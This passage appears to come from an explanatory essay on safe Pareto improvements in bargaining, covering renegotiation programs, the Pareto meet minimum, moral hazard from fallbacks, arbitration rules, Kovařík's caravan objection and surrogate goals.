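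The minimum also depends on which actions count as part of the game. In the full Demand Game, an armed country that invades an unarmed one gets 5, more than it can get any other way, so this outcome is efficient even though the victim gets −5. The PMM of the full game is therefore (−5, −5). Both countries would do better in a war, so a guarantee of the PMM would be worthless to them. The same is true whenever both sides do better in conflict than by surrendering. The two heirs who disputed a house would each get 2 from a lawsuit and 0 by giving way, so a guaranteed 0 wouldn't keep them out of court.

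### What each player adds to their set

To secure the minimum, player 1 adds her *Pareto meet projection* of the outcome a that the programs would otherwise reach. The projection contains every outcome b for which

u₁(b) ≥ max(m₁, u₁(a)) and u₂(b) = max(m₂, u₂(a)).

The first condition gives player 1 at least her minimum and at least what she had before. The second raises player 2 to his minimum if he was below it, and otherwise leaves his payoff unchanged. Player 2's projection is the same with the roles reversed.

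After a missed meeting, player 1's projection consists of Slot 1, Slot 3 and the lotteries between them, all of which give player 2 a payoff of exactly 1. Player 2's projection consists of Slot 2, Slot 3 and the lotteries between them. Slot 3 is the only outcome in both projections.

Player 1 has a good reason not to offer more. Suppose player 2's program accepts Slots 1 and 2, while player 1's accepts only Slot 1, so they meet in Slot 1. If player 1 also promises to accept Slot 2 whenever player 2's set doesn't include Slot 1, he can remove Slot 1 and raise his payoff from 1 to 3, while hers falls from 3 to 1. If she offers Slot 3 as the fallback instead, he gains nothing by removing Slot 1, because he gets 1 either way.

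### Why each player would make the addition

Macé and colleagues first explain the idea with two countries that must divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each country 50. Suppose the countries replace the war with an outcome that gives each 0, the same payoff as giving up the whole territory. If they bargain exactly as before, the replacement makes no difference when they agree and leaves each country 50 better off when they don't.

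Theorem 3 in DiGiovanni and colleagues extends this to programs that players choose separately. It assumes that both players know all the payoffs, that a common transitive selection rule is in place, and that players can produce every payoff combination a projection requires, if necessary by lottery. It also makes two assumptions about what the players believe:

- **The template isn't punished.** A program that doesn't follow the template responds to one that does exactly as it would respond to that program's default.
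- **The addition isn't punished.** If player 1 adds her projection, the only change in player 2's set is that it may gain outcomes from that projection. The same holds with the roles reversed.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Any program can be treated as one that follows the template. A program that never renegotiates behaves like one whose set of acceptable outcomes is always empty, because by the first assumption it treats other programs as it would treat their defaults.
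2. Take any program player 1 might use and any program she thinks player 2 might use. Call their result a. Player 1 now adds her projection of a to her set.
3. If player 2's set contains none of the added outcomes, the overlap stays the same, and so does the result.
4. If it contains some of them and the two sets didn't overlap before, the new overlap consists only of added outcomes. All of these are at least as good as a for both players.
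5. If it contains some of them and the sets did overlap before, the new overlap has gained outcomes that are at least as good as a for both players. Because the selection rule is transitive, the new result is also at least as good for both.

So adding her projection never makes player 1 worse off, whichever program she faces and however likely she thinks each one is. The same is true for player 2.

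Suppose both players add their projections of a result *a* that gave at least one of them less than the minimum. Both projections contain the outcome that gives each player the larger of their minimum and their payoff from *a*. This outcome is a Pareto improvement on *a*, so the selection rule can't pick *a* again. It also can't pick any outcome from the old overlap with different payoffs, because each of those is worse than *a* for someone. So it must pick an added outcome, and every added outcome gives both players at least their minimum.

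In the Scheduling Game, two players whose defaults are "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2" would therefore meet in Slot 3, even if neither had originally named any acceptable outcomes. Wrapping any pair of default programs in this way is an SPI (Proposition 4). Each player gets at least the larger of their default payoff and their minimum.

The theorem shows only that a player doesn't lose by adding the projection, so DiGiovanni and colleagues again assume that indifferent players will add it. The assumption matters here because, by a similar argument, player 1 also doesn't lose by adding only her favourite outcome, Slot 1. If player 2 likewise adds only Slot 2, their sets don't overlap and they fail to coordinate. Player 1 has a positive reason to add Slot 3 as well only if she sees some chance that player 2 will accept Slot 3 but not Slot 1.

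### Earlier routes to the same minimum

Rabin showed in 1994 that players in bargaining problems get at least their PMM payoffs if they can talk before they play and know each other's strategies. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, he also showed that this guarantee fails when players reason sensibly but may be wrong about each other's strategies. Vasco Santos found similar results in 2000 for players who take turns making announcements. The renegotiation result allows players to have mistaken beliefs, as in Rabin's second case, but they can read each other's programs and make binding conditional commitments.

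In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong discussed bargaining between agents with different ideas of fairness. Macé and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with a joint procedure that gives players at least the PMM if all of them use it. Theorem 3 adds a proof that each player would want to use it, which Yudkowsky didn't provide.

### Why more rounds don't guarantee more

Slot 3 wastes some of the possible gains, since an even draw between Slots 1 and 2 would give each player 2 on average. The players could keep renegotiating, using the result of each round as the default for the next. But DiGiovanni and colleagues prove in Proposition 5 that this doesn't guarantee a payoff meaningfully above the PMM in games where no two players can both get their best payoff. For any number of rounds, some beliefs that satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3 lead players to finish arbitrarily close to the PMM,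 even though both gain in every round.

The proof gives each player very optimistic beliefs. Suppose the Scheduling Game has ten rounds and the players start at (1, 1). Player 1 is almost sure that player 2 will accept a higher payoff for her each round, up to 2.99 in the last. She only has to let player 2's payoff rise from 1 to 1.01 for this deal to be possible, so she raises her limit on his payoff by 0.001 per round. Offering more wouldn't get her a better deal from the opponent she expects.

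If player 2 has the mirror image of these beliefs, each raises the other's limit by 0.001 per round. They reach (1.001, 1.001) after the first round and (1.01, 1.01) after the tenth, though both expected about 2.99. Each round improves on the last, and each player's program is the best choice given that player's beliefs.

The proposition shows that such beliefs are possible, not that they are common. Players with more moderate expectations could finish well above the minimum. In this example, both players would have done better if one of them had doubted that the other would concede nearly everything.

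### Comparison with an agreed lottery

A 50/50 lottery between Slots 1 and 2 gives each player, on average, twice what they get from Slot 3. But Macé and colleagues note that with a lottery of the kind Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed, the players must specify the improvement in advance, whereas Theorem 3 is about which improvement each player would choose to allow.

| | Agreed lottery | Renegotiating programs |
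|---|---|---|
| **Joint action** | Agree on the outcomes and the odds, then hold a draw and act on it | Use the same template and selection rule; each player chooses their set alone |
| **Beliefs** | The lottery is better than conflict, and the others will bargain as before | The others won't respond to the template or the added outcomes by bargaining harder |
| **Guarantee if bargaining fails** | The average payoffs of the agreed lottery | At least the PMM, or the default payoff if that is higher |
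| **Scheduling Game** | 2, 2 with even odds | 1, 1 |
| **Demand Game** | 1, 1 with even odds | 0, 0 on average |

If a draw picks Slot 1 with probability p, player 1 gets 1 + 2p on average and player 2 gets 3 − 2p. Each player therefore averages at least 1, whatever the value of p. Renegotiation guarantees each player that same minimum, which is what they would get from the other player's favourite lottery.

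The lottery is clearly better if the players can agree on its odds. If there is a probability f that they fail to agree and miss the meeting, an even draw has an expected value of 2(1 − f) for each of them. This is less than the 1 they each get from Slot 3 if f is above one half, which is plausible when two countries have different ideas of fair odds.

Sets can also produce compromises between the two. Suppose player 1's program accepts any improvement that gives player 2 at most 1.5, and player 2's accepts any that gives player 1 at most 1.8. Of the improvements both programs accept, (1.8, 1.5) is best for both players, and they can reach it by lottery. They get 3.3 of a possible total of 4, even though they disagree about what division is fair. If each had insisted on one exact lottery, they would have got nothing. But player 1 is now offering player 2 more than he would get in Slot 1,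 which gives player 2 a reason to refuse Slot 1, so the theorem no longer applies.

### Committing at different times

Theorem 3 assumes that players choose their programs independently. Suppose instead that player 1 publishes hers first. If her program demands Slot 1 with no fallback, player 2 does best to accept, since he would otherwise get nothing, and player 1 gets 3. If her program offers Slot 3 as a fallback, player 2 gets 1 from either slot, so he may refuse Slot 1, and player 1 then gets 1 instead of 3. Player 1 therefore has a reason to leave out the fallback unless she expects player 2 to break the tie in her favour.

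DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but he says this needs a more precise check because the order of moves changes the players' incentives.

One player's choice can also be evidence about the other's when neither sees the other's program. Macé and colleagues' theorem assumes that each player either thinks their own choice is almost no evidence about the other's or ignores such evidence. It doesn't cover two players who reason alike and do neither. Player 1 might expect player 2 to include a fallback if she does, which would give her another reason to include one. But she might also expect him to bargain harder if she includes one.

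### Judging opponents by coarse information

The belief assumptions are easiest to defend when players read each other's programs closely enough to see that an added fallback leaves the default demands unchanged. DiGiovanni raises the objection that players might use much coarser information, such as whether the other player uses SPIs at all.

Suppose player 2 doesn't renegotiate and checks only whether player 1's program follows the template. Suppose he also believes that 80% of players who use the template will give way if he insists on Slot 2. Insisting is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to him, while meeting in Slot 1 is worth 1, so he insists against every program with the template. If player 1's default is "always Slot 1" and player 2 would have given way to that program on its own, player 1 loses 3 by adopting the template.

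Player 2 could avoid this clash by reading the rest of her program. But if others know that he reads the details and gives way to anyone who insists, they have a reason to insist. So he may prefer to ignore the details, even though the two will sometimes fail to meet as a result. How often real bargainers would ignore the details is an open question, and the theorem requires players to be certain that it won't happen.

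### The unconditional fallback

Lukas Finnveden raises the most specific objection, which concerns the second belief assumption. A player who adds her projection in Algorithm 2 offers the fallback to any opponent who uses the template, however hard that opponent bargains. Player 2 gains nothing by refusing Slot 1 if he is certain to end up in Slot 3. But if player 1 might give him Slot 2, he can hold out for it without risk because he has the fallback.

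Suppose player 2 thinks that player 1 insists on Slot 1 with probability h, and will otherwise accept Slot 2 if he holds out for it. If he is willing to accept Slot 1, they meet there and he gets 1. Without a fallback, holding out is worth 3(1 − h) to him, so he should accept Slot 1 if h is above 2/3. With Slot 3 as a fallback, holding out is worth

h + 3(1 − h) = 3 − 2h,

which is more than 1 unless he is certain that she insists. He should therefore hold out against any program that offers the fallback. If h is above 2/3 and player 1 is in fact insisting, her offer of a fallback lowers her payoff from 3 to 1. She can no longer be certain that nobody will punish the addition, and step 5 of the argument fails.

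*Update for readers*, a note on the copy of Macé and colleagues' post on the online forum LessWrong, accepts that Finnveden's objection makes the argument "pretty questionable" for the current definition. It proposes that player 1 add her projection only if player 2 doesn't punish her for it. Her program could check whether player 2's rule accepts at least as many outcomes from her extended program as from her original one. If he drops Slot 1 only when he sees the fallback, she withdraws the fallback. His payoff from holding out is then only 3(1 − h) again, so he gains nothing by treating the extended program more harshly.

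The note calls this repair promising but expresses little confidence that it works. DiGiovanni also thinks a conditional offer should solve the problem, but says someone still has to confirm that it makes sense formally. One difficulty is that each program's offer might depend on how the other would respond to it, so the definition must ensure that the calculation ends. The July 2024 version of the post called the assumptions about beliefs "mild", while the version updated on July 4, 2026 calls them "arguably strong".

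Even if the repair works, it deals only with opponents who treat the extended program differently from the original. Player 2 might refuse Slot 1 to everyone because he expects most of the programs he meets to offer a fallback. He would then treat both versions of player 1's program the same way, so her check would not detect a problem.

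## Whether a fallback leads players to demand more

A safe improvement protects players who bargain as they would have without it. But a player who expects a clash to do less harm may decide to bargain harder, much as a driver with full insurance may take less care. Economists call this *moral hazard*. DiGiovanni argues that players who foresee this problem will join a safe improvement only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more.

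### The Demand Game with a milder war

Suppose war in the Demand Game gives each country −c, and Aliceland thinks that Bobbesia will demand with probability q. Demanding gives Aliceland 2(1 − q) − cq on average, and yielding gives it 1 − q. Demanding is therefore better if

q < 1/(1 + c).

This threshold is 1/4 with the original war payoff of −3, and rises to 1/2 if war gives each country −1 instead. If the countries replace war with mutual yielding, worth 1 to each, demanding gives Aliceland 2 − q, which is 1 more than it gets from yielding, whatever Bobbesia does.

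If both countries then always demand, each always gets 1. In the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each got 3/4 on average, so both gain. But Aliceland loses 1 if it would otherwise have taken the desert unopposed, so the change is no longer a safe improvement. The countries still get the maximum total of 2, so the change wastes nothing.

A fallback that is itself costly can leave both countries worse off. In the symmetric equilibrium, each country demands with probability 1/(1 + c) and gets c/(1 + c) on average, which falls as war becomes milder. The milder war breaks out so much more often that it does more harm overall:

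| Payoff to each country from a clash | Chance that each country demands | Average payoff to each country |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fallback that makes a clash worth 0 to each country corresponds to the Pareto meet minimum, which renegotiating programs guarantee. If the countries kept demanding a quarter of the time, this fallback would raise each country's average payoff by 3/16. If they adjust their demands to it, it lowers each country's average payoff by 3/4. Each country gains despite the higher demands only if the fallback is worth more than 3/4 to it.

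These losses depend on symmetric play. If everyone expects Aliceland to demand and Bobbesia to yield, making war somewhat milder doesn't change what either does, since Bobbesia still prefers the 0 it gets from yielding to the negative payoff from war.

A good fallback can also do harm if it is unreliable. Suppose both countries always demand because they expect a coin toss, but with probability t the arrangement breaks down and they fight. Each country's average payoff is (1 − t) − 3t = 1 − 4t, which is 0.6 if t is 10%. Demanding is still each country's best choice, but both would have done better without the coin toss. The arrangement has to work in more than 15 out of 16 clashes to give them a higher average payoff than the symmetric equilibrium of the original game.

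A fallback can also hurt a player who never agreed to it. Suppose Aliceland has to choose its demand before it learns whether Bobbesia has agreed to the coin toss. It thinks that Bobbesia will demand with probability 0.4 and has a 0.5 chance of having agreed. If both countries demand, Aliceland's expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1. Demanding is therefore worth 0.8 to Aliceland and yielding 0.6, so it demands. Without the possibility of a coin toss, demanding would have been worth 0, and Aliceland would have yielded. If Bobbesia demands and hasn't agreed to the toss, the countries now go to war, and Bobbesia gets −3 instead of the 2 it would have got if Aliceland had yielded.

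### A coin toss between two demands

The same incentive appears when the players can divide the prize. Suppose each names a share of a prize of size 1, and if the shares add up to more than 1, a fair coin decides whose demand they carry out. A player who asks for x against an incompatible demand of y gets, on average,

½x + ½(1 − y).

Once the demands clash, a player always does better by asking for more. Against an opponent who asks for y, a player who asks for everything gets 1 − y/2 on average, while the most they can get without a clash is 1 − y. If the opponent asks for half, for example, a player gets 0.5 by asking for half and averages 0.75 by asking for everything. So both ask for everything, and a coin flip decides which of them gets the whole prize.

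Players who care only about their average share lose nothing, since each still averages one half. Players with the square-root payoffs used earlier lose a good deal, because they value an even split much more than an all-or-nothing toss. Players also lose if each has to pay a fee, say 0.1, for every clash. An even split would avoid the fee and give each player 0.5, but a player who asks for everything against a demand of one half still averages 0.65. Both therefore ask for everything and average 0.4. The fee would have to be at least 0.25 to remove the gain from abandoning an even split.

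Specialists in labour disputes call this problem the *chilling effect*. Anbarci, Rong and Roy explain in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution* that arbiters often split the difference between the two sides' offers, which makes each side reluctant to concede anything before arbitration. In *final-offer arbitration*, which Stevens proposed in 1966 as a replacement, the arbiter has to pick one of the two offers. This can moderate demands if the sides believe that the arbiter favours fair offers. Choosing between the offers by coin toss would not moderate demands in this way, because a fair offer would be no more likely to be picked.

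### Arbitration that becomes less likely as demands diverge

One remedy is to leave some risk of a real breakdown. Suppose that arbitration follows a clash with a fixed probability p, and that both sides otherwise get nothing. An agreement that gives a player x then survives only if x is at least p(1 + x)/2, which is what the player would get on average by asking for everything. So both players must get at least p/(2 − p). At p = 1/2, any division that gives each side between a third and two thirds can survive. At p = 2/3, only the even split can, and above that no agreement survives. Both sides asking for everything remains an equilibrium in all these cases. Anbarci and colleagues report that a 2012 experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich confirmed that only this chilling equilibrium remains when arbitration is very likely.

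Their own model makes p depend on the demands, so that arbitration is less likely the further apart the two sides are. In their worked example, rescaled here to a prize of size 1, the probability of arbitration is

p = (1 − d²)ⁿ,

where d is the amount by which the two demands exceed the prize and n measures how strict the rule is. If both sides ask for 70%, d is 0.4. They then reach arbitration 84% of the time when n is 1, 42% when n is 5, and almost never when n is 50. When the arbiter is equally likely to pick either demand, the equilibrium looks like this:

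| n | Each side asks for | Chance of arbitration | Average share for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 83% | 41% |
| 5 | 55.0% | 95% | 48% |
| 50 | 50.5% | 99.5% | 49.8% |

A side that demands slightly more gets the extra amount if the arbiter picks its demand, but also makes a breakdown more likely. In equilibrium the two effects balance. A stricter rule makes arbitration less likely for any given pair of demands, but the demands move so much closer together that arbitration becomes more common overall.

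Anbarci and colleagues prove that this holds for a wide class of bargaining problems. As the rule gets stricter, all equilibria approach the Nash solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two players' gains. If both players believe the arbiter favours player 1 with probability 0.7, the equilibria approach an unequally weighted Nash solution, which for a simple prize is a 70–30 split.

However, the rule must make the probability of arbitration fall slowly when demands first become incompatible and quickly when they near the extremes. The paper also describes a plausible-looking rule under which the probability drops at once from 100% to about 50% when each side asks for slightly more than half. Neither side then risks asking for slightly more, so every exact division is an equilibrium again. Both sides asking for everything is also an equilibrium.

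For any fixed pair of demands, such arbitration is a safe improvement on a breakdown that leaves both sides with nothing. It gives up part of the possible gain to keep demands moderate. Players who care only about their average share would do slightly better with the plain coin toss, which gives them 50%. Risk-averse players do much better under the strict rule because they end up close to an even split.

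The result also assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs and reach an equilibrium, while Oesterheld and Conitzer designed safe improvements for players who can't predict how the game will go. The players must also let negotiations collapse when both would rather call the arbiter. In a second version of their model, Anbarci and colleagues replace the permanent collapse with another round of demands. The equilibria in which players use the same strategy in every round approach the first version's outcome, so delay can have the same effect as a permanent collapse.

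### What it means to keep demands the same

Another remedy is to require that players make the demands they would have made without the improvement. "Without the improvement" is hard to define, and DiGiovanni offers three definitions, which he calls working versions. Let p be the list of programs to which the players apply an improvement f. Player i's program is pᵢ before the improvement and f(p)ᵢ after it, and d(pᵢ) stands for the demands that pᵢ makes.

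*Demand preservation* means that d(f(p)ᵢ) = d(pᵢ) for every player. The coin toss for the desert satisfies this condition because each country demands or yields exactly as its original program would have, but a treaty under which both countries yield does not. Demand preservation only limits how f changes the programs, so a player can still choose a more aggressive pᵢ to begin with.

*Participation independence* requires demand preservation and that each player would have chosen the same pᵢ if the others had in fact kept their original programs. *Foreknowledge independence* requires demand preservation and that each player would have chosen the same pᵢ if they had *believed* beforehand that the others would keep their original programs.

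DiGiovanni separates the last two conditions with a player who demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had they known that it wouldn't. The table compares this player with two others:

| | Other side takes part | Other side doesn't take part | Player knows in advance that it won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither condition holds** | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| **Only participation independence holds** | 60% | 60% | 50% |
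| **Both conditions hold** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A sensible player can easily end up in the middle row. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will ask for 50% of a prize with probability 0.3, and for 40% otherwise. If player 1 asks for 50%, she is sure to get it. If she asks for 60%, she risks a clash, which leaves both players with nothing unless player 2 has joined a fallback that gives each of them 40%. Without the fallback, asking for 60% would get her 0.7 × 60% = 42% on average, so she would ask for 50%. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that player 2 has joined, the average rises to 42% + 0.3 × 0.9 × 40% = 52.8%, so she asks for 60%. If player 2 has not joined and asks for 50%, both get nothing, whereas without the fallback they would have split the prize evenly.

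Participation independence is justified because joining does not worsen player 2's bargaining position if player 1 would have made the same demands anyway. The condition always holds for the renegotiation programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues study. Players choose their programs independently, so neither can respond to the other's actual choice, and renegotiation leaves the default demands unchanged. Together with the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation, this is enough for each player to prefer joining. But the condition holds even when the default demands are as inflated as possible.

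DiGiovanni says the exact argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, although some researchers consider it important. Its main appeal is that players who refuse the improvement face the same demands as before, so the improvement can't backfire against them.

In the example, player 2 wants half the prize. If he is known for joining fallbacks, player 1 asks for 60%, and he ends up with the fallback's 40%. If he is known for refusing them, she asks for 50%, and he gets his half. He loses nothing by joining once she has made her demand, but he loses 10% of the prize by being known as someone who joins. Players whose behaviour others can predict therefore also have a reason to care about foreknowledge independence.

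DiGiovanni partly based the idea on threatener-neutrality, the condition that a surrogate goal (a harmless target for threats) should leave threateners with as much to gain as before. Baumann estimates what a target loses when this condition fails. Suppose carrying out a fully credible threat would cost the target T and the threatener C, and the two agree on the Nash solution, the payment R that maximises (T − R)(C + R). Then R = (T − C)/2. If a surrogate goal makes the threat cheaper to carry out, the target's payment rises by half of the threatener's saving. If the threat is to burn down a warehouse worth 50, a fall in C from 2 to 1 raises the payment from 24 to 24.5. The target still gains overall if this increase costs it less than the fires it avoids would have.

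### Kovařík's objection

DiGiovanni also credits the researcher Vojtěch Kovařík with the objection that the usual framing of safe improvements is unrealistic. Kovařík imagines a fairy who appears after the representatives have left to negotiate, when nobody can change their instructions. She offers the players a contract that replaces some bad outcomes with better ones. Nobody had heard of her, so nobody has adjusted their bargaining, and everyone can safely sign. In reality, players know in advance that such contracts exist, and they would have to act as if they didn't know for the improvement to work fully as intended.

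His example is a caravan that bandits may ambush. The bandits can carry real weapons or harmless ones, and the caravan's merchant instructs his guards either to give in or to resist. The merchant's payoff comes first:

| | Bandits carry real weapons | Bandits carry harmless weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Guards give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Guards resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the merchant's orders to his guards stay the same, harmless weapons are better for both sides, whatever those orders are. If the guards give in, each side gains 1. If they resist, the merchant gains 11 and the bandits gain 1. But a merchant who expects harmless weapons does best to order resistance, which gives him 9 instead of the 4 he would get by ordering the guards to give in. The bandits then get −1, compared with 3 when both sides expected real weapons. If the merchant can see what the bandits have committed to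 before he gives his orders, the bandits should refuse the improvement and keep their real weapons.

Kovařík then shows that both sides can lose. Suppose the other party is a group of rangers who keep the forest safe, and the caravan makes a loss without them. The rangers can leave for other work worth 1 to them, and the merchant can stay at home and get 0. Once resistance is worthwhile, the rangers leave, and the merchant's best option is then to stay at home. Both are worse off than with the original payoffs of 3 each.

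This can happen without anyone planning it. If merchants hire guards of varying temper and most ambushes are harmless, merchants with stubborn guards earn more, and stubborn guards become more common. Under Kovařík's payoffs, resisting is the better policy once more than half of the bandits carry harmless weapons. The other bandits then meet guards who fight, so some caravans suffer real battles they would have avoided before. An outsider would struggle to prove that the improvement had changed anyone's policy.

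Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew of this requirement and that players can often meet it. An agent that changes its own goals on the spot makes all its later decisions with the new goals. Players can also apply an improvement to one isolated dispute by sending lawyers whose contracts pay them according to the substitute game. A client may beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns more by ignoring the plea. Oesterheld conceded that a client might pick a more aggressive lawyer because of the arrangement. He also accepted that it would be a problem if someone planned to hand their affairs to an AI in twenty years and, knowing the AI would have surrogate goals, made many other decisions differently in the meantime.

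Another reply is that the merchant should promise more than equal treatment. If he only promises that his guards will respond to harmless weapons as they do to real ones, he can order them to resist both. He should instead promise to follow the policy that would be best if all bandits carried real weapons, even when they don't. The bandits should accept only this stronger promise. Kovařík agreed, but didn't see how anyone could make the stronger promise credible, since a world without the improvement might have had a very different history. The two promises correspond closely to DiGiovanni's last two conditions. A merchant whose guards always resist satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

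### The justification gap

Kovařík's objection concerns players who change their default. Oesterheld raised a related problem about the default itself in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. As the Center on Long-Term Risk summarises it, a safe improvement may be better than every strategy in some original set, but that doesn't explain why players should choose it over strategies outside the set. For example, Aliceland could order Alice to demand the desert instead of leaving the decision to her.

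Suppose Aliceland thinks that Alice, left to herself, would demand the desert half the time, and that Bob will demand it 10% of the time whatever Aliceland does. The coin toss is worth 1 to each country. Aliceland then expects these payoffs:

| Aliceland's instruction | War follows a clash | A coin toss follows a clash |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice decides** | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| **Alice must demand** | 1.5 | 1.9 |

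The safety guarantee covers the step from left to right in each row, and it holds for any forecast of what Bob will do. But Aliceland may be choosing between the top right cell and the bottom left one, a comparison the guarantee doesn't cover. If Bob demands with probability q, ordering Alice to demand and risking war is worth 2 − 5q, while letting her decide under the coin toss is worth 1.5 − q. Ordering her to demand is better if q is below 1/8. So a country with no forecast has no basis for choosing between the two, even though the main appeal of the improvement was that it avoided the need for a forecast.

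DiGiovanni separates this from the question of whether a player would join an improvement that is better than every possible original strategy. With such an improvement, there is no special default to defend. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim for one with their renegotiation programs, which can take any program as the default. Aliceland can then add renegotiation to "always demand" as it could to any other default, which moves it from the bottom left cell to the bottom right.

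This closes the gap in one sense, since a player attracted to another strategy can add renegotiation to it too. But the bottom right cell is also the one Bobbesia has most reason to fear. Aliceland expects 1.9 there only if Bobbesia keeps demanding just 10% of the time. If Bobbesia reasons the same way, both countries demand every time and get 1 each. Renegotiation therefore gives players a reason to improve on their defaults, but they still have to worry about which defaults this improvement encourages.

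### Which commitment to make first

Oesterheld discusses another way to close the gap, which he calls *decision factorization*. Players first decide whether to adopt the improvement, and only then whether to make any other commitments. DiGiovanni notes that Oesterheld recommends this order for surrogate goals in particular.

DiGiovanni explains why it might matter whether a firm adopts a surrogate goal before or after it sets its policy on blackmail. Suppose the firm plans to give its negotiator a surrogate goal, so that blackmailers will threaten a heap of straw instead of a warehouse. If the firm writes the policy first, the people who write it don't care about straw. They can tell the negotiator never to pay, since they expect to lose nothing when a blackmailer carries out his threat. A blackmailer who learns of this policy has no reason to threaten the straw and may go back to threatening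 the warehouse. If the firm adopts the surrogate goal first and leaves the policy to the negotiator, the negotiator will mind losing the straw as much as the warehouse, and so has no reason to take a harder line than before.

The same step might also make the promise easier to check. A player could let others verify that the negotiator has the new goal and decides everything, instead of proving what the player would have demanded without the improvement. DiGiovanni lists this as a question for research. It would help with the negotiator's demands, but the player must still avoid changing anything that could bias them, including the choice of negotiator.

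The advice is hard to follow for anyone who has already taken a position. A government that has promised its voters never to yield the desert can't go back and adopt a coin toss before making that promise. DiGiovanni therefore worries that early commitments could permanently rule out surrogate goals, especially if foreknowledge independence is necessary. But a general rule against early commitments could also do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that trying to keep a safe improvement possible might delay the commitments that would support it.
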